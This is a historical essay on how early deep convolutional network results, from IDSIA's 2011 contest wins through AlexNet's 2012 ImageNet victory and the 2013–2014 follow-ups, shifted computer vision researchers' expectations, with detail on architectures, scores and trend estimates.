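# How early deep convolutional network results changed expert expectations about AI progress

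## What researchers expected of neural networks before 2011

Deep convolutional neural networks are computer programs that learn to recognise images from labelled examples. In 2011 and 2012 they won a series of image recognition contests, ending in autumn 2012 with the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. That year's winner, AlexNet, named after its lead author, Alex Krizhevsky, beat the runner-up by nearly eleven percentage points, and people who write about AI often date the present boom from that win. The effect of these wins on expert opinion is harder to establish than the scores, and it depends on what the experts thought beforehand.

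In 2010 most computer vision researchers did not use neural networks and saw little reason to start. The technique was more than twenty years old, and American banks had used it to read cheques. Researchers had tried it or watched others try it, and had moved on for reasons that looked fairly sound given the data and computers they had.

### Hand-designed features and a classifier

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them, even if the picture still shows the same dog. Researchers therefore first used hand-designed methods to turn the pixels into a description that changed less. Two popular methods were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which picks out distinctive points and records the directions in which brightness changes around each, and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which divides the image into a grid and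 counts the edge directions in each cell.

A second program, the classifier, then learned from labelled examples which descriptions went with which category. This was usually a support vector machine, which treats each description as a point in a many-dimensional space and searches for the boundary that separates two categories with the widest gap.

Yann LeCun, who had worked on convolutional networks since the late 1980s, presented this two-stage design in his slides as the standard approach to improve on. LeCun (2009) called kernel machines, which include support vector machines, the most common architecture in machine learning, and described learning the features as the next frontier. LeCun (2010) again stressed that the first stage learns nothing. In June 2012, Fergus, Lee and colleagues (2012) made the same criticism in *Deep Learning Methods for Vision*, a full-day tutorial at CVPR,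 the leading computer vision conference. They granted that SIFT and HOG underpinned many successful systems, but objected that such features capture only low-level edges and that researchers had found it hard to design good features for higher-level structure, such as object parts. All of these researchers advocated learned features, but their description of standard practice is not in dispute.

### A network that learns its own features

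A neural network is a chain of layers made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. A convolutional network is restricted so that its early layers apply the same small set of weights (a filter) at every position of the image.

A small example makes this concrete. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, described a network for reading handwritten digits:

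1. The input is an image of 29 × 29 pixels.
2. Five filters, each 5 × 5, slide across it two pixels at a time. Each produces a 13 × 13 map of where its pattern occurs.
3. A second layer does the same to those maps and produces fifty smaller ones, each 5 × 5. (A map of width n shrinks to width (n − 3)/2.)
4. Two ordinary layers follow, in which every unit connects to every unit before it: 100 units, then 10, one for each digit.

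Connecting each of the first layer's 841 inputs to each of its 845 outputs would take about 710,000 weights, whereas five shared filters need only 125, plus a few constants. Sharing weights also builds in the fact that neighbouring pixels in a picture are related. Simard and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary network does not use the layout of the pixels, so it would do exactly as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way and the network were retrained.

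Training starts from small random weights. The network classifies an image of a digit, and a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error E to calculate how much each weight w contributed. The procedure for updating the weights then changes each one slightly to reduce the error, replacing w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the change. After many rounds, the first-layer filters in this network looked like detectors for edges and intersections, though nobody had programmed any. The first two layers thus extract features, as SIFT or HOG does, and the last two classify them, with a single error signal training both pairs of layers.

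### Two waves and a long decline

Neural networks had already been fashionable twice. The first wave, in the 1950s, used networks with a single layer, and enthusiasm faded once researchers saw how little they could compute. The second came in the 1980s, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which others had described earlier and which made networks with several layers trainable. Kunihiko Fukushima had by then proposed a layered design based on findings about the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train a network of that kind that could read postcodes.

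LeCun's system was a commercial success. At one point it read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz quoted in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, from the newsletter Understanding AI. Results on larger, messier images were poor, though, and interest faded. The newsletter's author took an AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008 and came away with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

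Most accounts of the decline in neural network research come from people looking back after 2012, when neural networks had already succeeded. The 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues is better evidence because it predates that success. Simard and colleagues reported that the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had observed in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated with a lower chance of acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated with a higher one. This would have steered ambitious students towards support vector machines, though it does not prove prejudice, since the neural network papers may have been worse that year.

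*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history that draws on interviews with French computer scientists, describes 1995 to 2007 as a time of scarce institutional support and rejected papers, when a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio survived on money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One anonymous vision researcher, interviewed in March 2018, recalled that when LeCun came to the lab as a guest professor, nobody wanted to eat with him.

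LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had also kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular, called this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*. He pointed to records that convolutional networks had set before the contest, including his own group's in 2011. His examples mostly show that a few laboratories were still using the technique, not that mainstream researchers were paying attention to it.

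### Reasons for doubt

Vision researchers wanted results on photographs, and neural networks had produced few. The networks' best scores came on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of single handwritten digits that much of the vision community regarded as a toy. Simard and colleagues reached an error of 0.4 percent on it, against 0.6 percent for the best support vector machine in their comparison. Even LeCun, the chief advocate of convolutional networks, made limited claims for them. On a conference panel around 2008, he listed handwriting, face detection and object recognition "with few classes and lots of training samples" as the tasks where convolutional networks trained on labelled data worked very well. The benchmarks the field cared about had many classes and few samples. Caltech 101, a standard one, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, or roughly 90 per category.

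Researchers also worried about overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable weights memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. Small datasets made this worry acute. Choosing one label out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet challenge supply roughly 12 million bits, while AlexNet had 60 million weights to set. Even with that much data, AlexNet needed special measures against overfitting. By the same rough count, the whole of Caltech 101 supplies only around 60,000 bits, so a network of AlexNet's size would have overfitted it badly.

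Reviewers also objected to the mathematics of training deep networks. The error of a support vector machine is a convex function of its weights, so the error surface is a single bowl and going downhill always leads to the lowest possible error. A deep network's error surface has many valleys, and training may stop in a poor one. "They're not convex!" was the constant objection from reviewers, one French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues. In 2007, after NIPS turned down the deep learning group's papers, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He argued that experimental results should take priority over theory, and that if networks reliably trained well without a guarantee, theorists were studying the wrong thing. The two sides were weighing different risks. Convexity guarantees the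 best weights for a model whose features somebody chose by hand, but the model will still perform poorly if those features are poor.

Few people could check LeCun's claim. A researcher told Cardon and colleagues that five laboratories in the world knew how to train these networks and that everyone else failed. In 2003, Simard and colleagues had complained about the belief that good results required "arcane black magic", and had offered their simple design in response.

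The last objection was that neural networks, however accurate, taught nobody how to design a vision system. According to a prologue added to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper in which Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton presented AlexNet, reviewers for the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators for this reason. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that most vision researchers of the time thought such a system needed careful design by someone who understood the task, and assumed that showing a network pictures and names would never be enough. The prologue dates the rejection to "four years ago", the same words it uses for AlexNet's victory, so the episode belongs to about 2012 and shows how long the attitude lasted. The account of the reviewers' reasoning also comes from researchers on the other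 side of the dispute, whose approach later prevailed. The objection as reported is still coherent, because someone who wants to understand vision, and not just build a machine that does it, may reasonably ask how much a network's 60 million fitted parameters explain.

Krizhevsky and colleagues say that many researchers concluded "incorrectly" that training deep networks from random weights was too difficult. They also explain that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than the 1980s could supply. A reader commenting under the Understanding AI article concluded that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the components did not work until somebody combined them. That seems fair as a description of what networks could do in 2005, but less fair as a defence of anyone who thought they would never work.

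### Speech recognition moves first

Some researchers had begun to change their minds before 2011, mainly outside computer vision. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a neural network to recognise speech on graphics processors, chips made for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. According to Understanding AI, the quality of the results surprised him, and he told a conference audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. A timeline of methods in LeCun (2013) shows speech recognition moving to deep networks in 2010. For object recognition, it lists SIFT or HOG with a support vector machine from 2005 and 2006, some convolutional networks trained partly on unlabelled images in 2009 and 2010, and purely supervised convolutional networks only in 2012. Speech researchers had therefore seen deep networks succeed while vision researchers kept using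 their earlier methods.

### ImageNet and its critics

Fei-Fei Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, though the dataset eventually settled the debate about them in computer vision. She had built an earlier image dataset, Caltech 101, as a doctoral student. For ImageNet, she took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and wanted hundreds or thousands of photographs for each.

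Colleagues thought Fei-Fei Li's plan for ImageNet was excessive. According to Understanding AI's account of her memoir, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Some of the doubt was practical. *Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk by Li and Deng, reconstructs the original estimate of the labelling time. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images per category, and three people checking each image at two images a second, the work would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made the project feasible by giving it access to 49,000 workers in 167 countries.

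Colleagues of the ImageNet team doubted that more data would help. They saw little reason to attempt thousands of object categories when programs could not yet recognise one reliably. Researchers at the time focused on building better models, which they tested on small image collections. PASCAL VOC, the most respected contest, had 20 categories and about 30,000 images, while ImageNet would reach 15 million images in some 22,000 categories. Kai Li, a senior specialist in computer architecture, was one of the few who backed the project, according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. The CVPR conference accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009, but only as a poster.

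Support vector machines won the first two contests on the dataset, in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner was only slightly better than the first. These results did little to support Li's case. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right, and they more or less had been, given the methods people were entering.

### Method, reach and timing

"Neural networks are a backwater" can express several different opinions, and it matters which one a given piece of evidence bears on.

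A belief about method concerns which technique works best for recognising images. The researcher who chose HOG and a support vector machine over a convolutional network in 2010 held such a belief. A belief about reach concerns how much of intelligence a technique can eventually produce. Another commenter under the Understanding AI article, who claimed to have worked for more than thirty years in symbolic AI (the tradition that programs explicit rules and logic), admitted never having thought neural networks could do more than character recognition. A belief about timing concerns when human-level AI will arrive, which the same commenter predicted would be "not in this decade, I'd say".

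A contest result is direct evidence of how well a method works on the contest's task. Concluding that the method will work on other problems requires assuming that they resemble sorting photographs, where labelled examples are plentiful and each question has one right answer. Planning a journey or following an argument may not be like that. Predicting when AI will handle such problems requires further assumptions about how many obstacles remain and how fast money, data and computing power will arrive.

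A little probability shows how weak the last link can be. Let F be the claim that neural networks reach far, and D the claim that human-level AI arrives by some date. Then

P(D) = P(D | F) × P(F) + P(D | not F) × (1 − P(F)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher puts D at 50 percent if F is true and at 40 percent if F is false, because some other approach might get there anyway. If she gives F a 10 percent chance, her P(D) is 41 percent. If a striking result then raises F to 50 percent and changes nothing else, her P(D) rises to 45 percent. Her estimate of the date has barely changed, even though she has changed her mind dramatically about neural networks. The same result would change the estimate much more for someone who thinks that little besides neural networks could work.

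A count of papers that use convolutional networks is good evidence of which method researchers preferred, but very poor evidence of when they expected human-level AI. Recollections can also leave out timing. The commenter from symbolic AI clearly changed their mind about how much neural networks could do, but left no record of when, as of 2010, they would have expected human-level AI, so nobody can tell whether their expected date changed.

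## The image recognition results of 2011 to 2014 and how far they departed from the trend

Deep convolutional networks had won image recognition contests before AlexNet. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, won four with them between May 2011 and September 2012, the last of them shortly before AlexNet's ImageNet result. Anyone who followed those contests had reason to revise their view of deep convolutional networks more than a year before most vision researchers did.

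### Four contests before ImageNet

The main advantage of Cireşan's group was speed. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) presented a program that trained convolutional networks on graphics processors. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) estimated that such code ran 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code on a standard computer, and that standard computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s. With that much computing power, the group could train networks of six to ten layers from random weights, using plain backpropagation on labelled images.

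Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, an anniversary article on his own website, lists the four wins:

- May 2011: recognising handwritten Chinese characters.
- August 2011: recognising traffic signs.
- Spring 2012: dividing an image into its parts. The reference list of *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (2013), a later paper on the group's method, identifies the images as electron microscope pictures and the parts as the membranes of nerve cells.
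- September 2012: finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue.

Some of the dates are uncertain. Schmidhuber's article gives both March and May for the 2012 segmentation contest, and Schmidhuber (2012), an announcement from March of that year, dates the Chinese contest to June 2011. The ranking matters more than the dates, and it deserves some trust because, as Schmidhuber points out in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), only the organisers knew the test sets, so teams could not tune their programs to the answers.

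The traffic sign contest is the best documented. Each program had to identify which of 43 kinds of German road sign appeared in a small colour picture. The winning entry, from Schmidhuber's group, got 0.56 percent wrong. People got 1.16 percent wrong on average on the same test, and the next best program, another convolutional network from Yann LeCun's group, got 1.69 percent wrong. Schmidhuber says the best method without a neural network made six times as many errors as his group's entry.

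Cireşan and colleagues describe a slightly better version in their 2012 report. They trained 25 networks on 26,640 pictures of signs, preparing the pictures in five ways, and averaged the networks' answers. Training took 37 hours on four graphics processors. The system made 68 errors on 12,569 test pictures (0.54 percent), while people would have made about 146 at their average error rate.

Schmidhuber calls this the first superhuman result in a computer vision contest. That describes the score fairly, but the task was narrow. The dataset's makers had already found each sign and marked its position, so the program did not have to find signs in a street scene. The 1.16 percent figure is an average, so it doesn't show how well the most careful person did. Accounts of the comparison also differ. An interviewer for The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions*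 (2012), citing the New York Times, wrote that the program had beaten "a human expert", while Schmidhuber compares it with an average over test subjects.

Cireşan and colleagues report a benchmark result for Chinese characters, separate from the contest score. Their network learned to distinguish 3,755 characters from 938,679 training examples. Its error rate was 6.5 percent, compared with 10.01 percent for the best earlier method. The dataset had nearly four times as many categories as the ImageNet challenge and about three quarters as many training images, and the group estimated that training on an ordinary processor would have taken more than a year. However, the images were far simpler than photographs, each showing one character centred on a blank background.

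In February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues reported cutting the best published error on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories such as birds, cats and planes, from 18.5 to 11.2 percent, a reduction of 39 percent. AlexNet's error at the ImageNet challenge that autumn was 37 percent below the runner-up's. A convolutional network had therefore already achieved a similar relative improvement on photographs, though very small ones. Few people in computer vision took much notice until ImageNet.

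Most of the information about the contests comes from Schmidhuber, who has argued for years that his group deserves more credit, which is a reason for some caution about his retrospective article. The 2012 report is harder to discount because he and his colleagues published its numbers before AlexNet was a rival for the credit.

### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who entered the 2012 ImageNet challenge as SuperVision, used the same general design on a larger scale. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* acknowledges that the layout of their network resembles that of the one Cireşan's group used.

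The network has eight layers with learned weights and takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. In the first layer, 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels slide across the image four pixels at a time. Four more convolutional layers follow, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Max-pooling after the first, second and fifth convolutional layers shrinks their output by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each come next, followed by a final layer of 1,000 units, one for each category. The network converts the final layer's outputs into probabilities.

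The 60 million weights are spread very unevenly across the network's layers. The first layer has only 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 because of weight sharing. By the end of the fifth layer, the image has become 256 maps of 6 × 6 values, or 9,216 numbers, and connecting each of those to 4,096 units takes 37.7 million weights. None of the convolutional layers holds more than 1 percent of the weights, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any of the middle ones lowered the accuracy of the network's top prediction by about two percentage points.

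Training a network of this size was slow, and one of the two main ways the team sped it up was by changing the function that each unit applies to its summed input. Many earlier networks, including Cireşan's, used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large positive or negative inputs. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of this curve, so a unit on the flat part hardly learns. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which compute f(x) = max(0, x) and have a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with rectified linear units reached 25 percent training error six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangents. In slides from 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues rated the older function "very bad (slow to train)".

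The team also used two graphics processors, both Nvidia GTX 580 cards. Each had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each card held half the filters and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The network went through the training images about 90 times, which took five to six days. Compared with a network that had half as many filters per convolutional layer and fitted on one card, the two-card version made 1.2 percentage points fewer top-5 errors. (Top-5 error, the contest's measure, is the share of images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple.)

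The other problem was overfitting. "It overfits a lot", the slides admit. The team used two countermeasures:

- Data augmentation makes new training examples from old ones. Each stored image was 256 × 256 pixels, and the program cut out a random 224 × 224 piece and sometimes flipped it left to right, which gives 2,048 variants of every photograph. It also shifted the colours slightly, to imitate changes in lighting.
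- Dropout switches off each unit in the two 4,096-unit layers with probability one half, at random, every time the network sees an image. A unit cannot then rely on any particular other unit being there, so it has to learn something useful in many combinations. At test time all the units are on, and the program halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

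Little of this was new in principle. Schmidhuber traces rectified linear units to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969 and the idea behind dropout to Stephen Hanson in 1990. He argues that neither was needed to win contests, since his own group had won without them. His group's results support him for small images, but on ImageNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported substantial overfitting without dropout and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using older activation functions.

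### The scores, and why AlexNet has two

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives the results for its first five years. The table includes only entries trained on the images the organisers supplied.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up's error | Winner's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 33.6% | Hand-designed features and a support vector machine |
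| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 31.0% | Hand-designed features and support vector machines |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 26.2% | Convolutional networks |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 7.3% | Convolutional networks |

The 2012 runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, combined classifiers for several kinds of hand-designed feature, including SIFT. Oxford came next with an error of 27.0 percent, followed by Xerox, working with the French institute INRIA, at 27.1 percent. These three experienced teams used similar methods and finished within a point of one another, almost ten points behind AlexNet. Luck in the choice of test images cannot explain the gap. The contest used 100,000 test images, and Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9 percent confidence interval at 16.0 to 16.8 percent for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for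 Tokyo. AlexNet also won the contest's other main task, which required programs to name an object and mark its location, with an error of 34.2 percent against Oxford's 50.0.

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3 percent, but the official results published by ImageNet (2012) also list 16.4 percent, because the team submitted two entries. A single network had an error of 18.2 percent. One entry averaged the predictions of five such networks, all trained on the supplied images, and had an error of 16.4 percent. The other entry added two more networks, which the team had first trained on the whole of ImageNet as it stood in autumn 2011. Averaging all seven reduced the error to 15.3 percent.

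Krizhevsky and colleagues put 15.3 percent in the summary of their paper, which is why that number spread. The 16.4 percent figure is the right one for comparing methods, because it and Tokyo's result both came from training on only the supplied images. The lead over Tokyo is 9.8 percentage points using 16.4 percent and 10.9 using 15.3 percent. Most of that lead came from the basic design, since a single network without any averaging would have won by eight points.

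Human scores provide another rough comparison. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes the group's informal trial in which five untrained people took the ImageNet test. They got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81 percent, so AlexNet scored above the median and below the best. Practice helps a lot. In a study by Russakovsky and colleagues, an annotator who practised on 500 images then made 5.1 percent errors on 1,500 test images, while another who practised on only 100 made 12.0 percent errors. Many of the mistakes came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. AlexNet in 2012 was roughly as good as someone taking the test for the first time, and well short of someone who had studied for it.

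### How far ahead of the trend

The winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points. The simplest forecast assumes the same drop every year, which gives 23.4 percent for 2012 and reaches AlexNet's 16.4 percent only at the end of 2014. By this measure, AlexNet arrived about three years early.

A straight line is a poor model of an error rate, because it eventually falls below zero. Going from 50 percent error to 49 is also presumably much easier than going from 2 percent to 1. One alternative is to assume that the error shrinks by a constant percentage. It shrank by 8.5 percent from 2010 to 2011, so the number of years n that the 2011 winner would need to reach AlexNet's score satisfies

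25.8 × 0.915ⁿ = 16.4,

which gives n ≈ 5.1. AlexNet took one year, so it was about four years early. Another alternative is to count how many images a program handles per mistake, which is 1 divided by the error rate. That rose from 3.55 to 3.88 between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet raised it to 6.10. The table shows how the choice of scale changes the answer.

| Assumed trend | Forecast for 2012 | How early 16.4% came | How early 15.3% came |
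|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls 2.4 points a year | 23.4% | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Error falls 8.5 percent a year | 23.6% | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Images per mistake rise by 0.33 a year | 23.8% | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses these three scales and the 16.4 percent score, and reaches the same figures, rounded to three, four and six years. It is part of a study of technologies that made many years of progress at once. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years and concluded that AlexNet was not one. The result was still unusual, because the field made four to seven years of progress in one year. But the finding counts against the idea that the old methods would have needed decades to approach AlexNet's performance, at least if they had kept improving at their previous pace.

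That last condition matters a lot because the previous pace is based on only two data points. A line fits any two points perfectly, so it can't show how much the scores normally vary. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

The entry list for 2010 shows how fragile the estimate is. Xerox, which won in 2011 with 25.8 percent, had come second in 2010 with 33.6. If NEC had stayed at home in 2010, the winning error would have fallen by 7.8 points the next year, the forecast for 2012 would have been 18.0 percent, and AlexNet would have been about ten weeks early. One team's decision to enter is enough to turn a three-year jump into almost nothing. (Xerox did not in fact keep up that pace. Its 2012 entry was slightly worse than its 2011 entry.)

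The test also changed. Russakovsky and colleagues replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. They argue that the scores are still comparable because the size of the dataset hardly changed. That seems roughly right, but the 2012 test was probably a little harder. A single network of AlexNet's design had an error rate of 17.0 percent on the 2010 test and 18.2 percent on the 2012 test.

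Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test images, which allows a comparison unaffected by the change in categories. The lowest error rate in the 2010 contest was 28.2 percent, and the lowest published since then was 25.7 percent, in a 2011 paper. A single AlexNet reached 17.0 percent. Extending the trend line as before puts this result two and a half years ahead of the trend, even without averaging several networks. This is close to the estimate from the contest winners, so the new categories probably did not cause the jump. However, this estimate also relies on few earlier results.

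The 2013 and 2014 results are more informative than the 2012 jump itself. A researcher who treated AlexNet in autumn 2012 as a single leap, and expected progress to return to 2.4 points a year, would have forecast error rates of 14.0 percent for 2013 and 11.6 percent for 2014. The winners scored 11.7 and 6.7 percent. Convolutional networks had roughly doubled the pace in percentage points. The relative change was greater still, with the error falling by 29 percent in 2013 and 43 percent in 2014, compared with 8.5 percent in the last year of the old methods. Nobody could have known from the 2012 scores alone that the pace would increase this much, so people who were cautious that autumn were not being unreasonable.

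### Whether the result carried over to other images

One doubt researchers raised at the time was whether the method would work outside ImageNet, since a network might win there by exploiting something peculiar to that dataset. Krizhevsky and colleagues partly addressed this in their own paper by testing their network on a larger set of ImageNet images, with 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error was 40.9 percent, against 60.9 percent for the best published method.

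In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt AlexNet from its published description and got 18.1 percent error, within 0.1 points of the original. This ruled out a fluke or a trick that only the Toronto team knew. They also made pictures of what each layer responded to. Early layers responded to edges and corners, the fourth to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The pictures showed that the first layer was missing some patterns of intermediate fineness, so Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and moved them in smaller steps. A single network with these changes got 16.5 percent error, about the same as five AlexNet networks combined.

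In "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", Zeiler and Fergus tested whether features learned from ImageNet were useful for other datasets. They froze the first seven layers of a network trained on ImageNet and replaced the last layer with a new one, which they trained on another dataset's categories. If the frozen layers had learned features useful only for ImageNet, the network should have performed poorly on the new dataset. To keep the test fair, they searched the new datasets for photographs that also appeared in ImageNet, found 44 in Caltech 101 and 243 in Caltech 256, and retrained the ImageNet network without them.

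On Caltech 101, with 30 training images per category, the network classified 86.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for the best earlier method. On Caltech 256, with 60 per category, it classified 74.2 percent correctly, compared with 55.2 percent. With only six training images per category, it beat the best earlier method trained on 60. Zeiler and Fergus said this called into question the use of benchmarks with small training sets.

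When Zeiler and Fergus trained the same network from scratch on the Caltech images, its accuracy fell to 46.5 percent on Caltech 101 and 38.8 percent on Caltech 256. The sceptics of 2010 had therefore been right that such a network would do badly when trained only on a small dataset, which was the experiment they could have run. They had not foreseen that someone could train the network once on a huge dataset and then reuse most of it on small ones.

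Zeiler and Fergus did less well on the older PASCAL VOC contest. Their network scored 79.0 percent on the 2012 classification task, against 82.2 percent for the best method, and won in only 5 of the 20 categories. PASCAL images show whole scenes, often with several objects, while the network could give only one answer per image. Zeiler and Fergus did not adjust for this, so the score understates what the method could do. Still, in 2013 there was a major benchmark on which a network trained on ImageNet had not beaten the best method.

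Object detection was a harder test, in which a program has to find every object in a scene and draw a box around each. A box usually counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box exceeds half of the area the two cover together. The score, mean average precision, rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms, and a perfect score is 100 percent. PASCAL VOC had long been the standard benchmark, and in 2013 the ImageNet organisers added a larger task modelled on it, with 200 categories that included close counterparts of all 20 in PASCAL.

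Convolutional networks did not take over object detection at once. The 2013 winner, from the University of Amsterdam, scored 22.6 percent with hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores afterwards. OverFeat, a system from LeCun's group that slid a convolutional network across the image, scored 19.4 percent. R-CNN, by Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley, was the approach that worked. It picks out regions of the image that might contain an object, runs each through a convolutional network already trained on a large set of labelled photographs, and classifies the result. Russakovsky and colleagues report that R-CNN reached 31.4 percent on the same test images with the 2013 detection data.

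R-CNN had an advantage over Amsterdam's system because it had also trained on the ImageNet classification images. Russakovsky and colleagues found that such extra data improved other systems by 1.3 and 3.4 points. R-CNN's lead was 8.8 points, so the data probably account for less than half of it. In 2014 a team from the National University of Singapore built on R-CNN to win the detection task for entries without outside data, with 37.2 percent, and Google's GoogLeNet reached 43.9 percent with outside data. Detection requires a program to deal with cluttered scenes and an unknown number of objects. Success at it was therefore better evidence that convolutional networks could handle a wider range of tasks than another win at classifying photographs would have been, though detection was still far from any task outside vision.

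### Who used the method in 2013 and 2014

In 2012 AlexNet's team was the only one of six in the ImageNet challenge to rely on a convolutional network. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. The contest also grew, from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. AlexNet's 16.4 percent error rate had been almost ten points lower than any other team's in 2012, but nine of the 18 teams that entered the classification task in 2013 beat it.

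This is strong evidence about which method people thought would win, but weaker evidence of a deep change of mind. Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, so their method was easy to copy, and a team that wanted a good score had good reason to copy it whatever it thought about neural networks in general. Many of the 2013 teams had also never entered before, and newcomers who start with the winning method raise its share without anyone changing their mind.

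Some teams did switch to convolutional networks, though. The Oxford group described its 2012 entry, which used SIFT features and support vector machines, as a "conventional pipeline". Its error rate was 27.0 percent. In 2014 two of the same researchers, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, entered convolutional networks with up to 19 layers, more than twice as many as AlexNet. They came second in classification, with an error rate of 7.3 percent, and first in locating objects.

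## What researchers said at the time and what they recalled later

Oxford's switch to convolutional networks shows which method its researchers expected to win in 2014, but not when they changed their minds or whether they had changed them about anything larger than a contest. Testimony can help, but most of it dates from years later, when the outcome was known, and much of it comes from the winners. Researchers who doubted AlexNet in 2012 had little reason to write about it afterwards unless they had changed their minds. People also tend to remember their old opinions as closer to the truth than they were. A remark from October or November 2012 is therefore better evidence than a similar one from 2017 or 2023, even if the later witness is sincere.

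### The Florence workshop

The ImageNet organisers presented the 2012 results at a workshop in Florence that October, during the European Conference on Computer Vision. Fei-Fei Li had a baby at home in California and had planned not to go, but she changed her mind when she saw AlexNet's score. According to Understanding AI's account of her memoir, she first reacted with disbelief, because she and most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact". By her own account, the result changed her view of neural networks as a method, but she wrote this about a decade later, after AlexNet had made her dataset famous.

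*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), the organisers' slides for the session, lists half an hour for Li to present the results, 25 minutes each for the Oxford, Tokyo and Toronto teams, and a final half hour for discussion. Toronto was the last team to present, and Alex Krizhevsky spoke for it in a room where some people were standing.

After the talk, Yann LeCun stood up in the audience and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", adding, "This is proof", according to Cade Metz's book, which was published roughly a decade later and is quoted by Understanding AI. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum in California, Hsu (2025) writes that LeCun pronounced it a turning point for AI, which is a much bolder claim because it reaches beyond computer vision. Hsu lists Metz's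 book as a reference and thanks Metz for clarifications, so he is probably retelling the same anecdote and broadening what LeCun said.

LeCun had been the chief advocate of convolutional networks for decades, and neither version shows him changing his mind. In Florence, he thought he had evidence that might persuade others.

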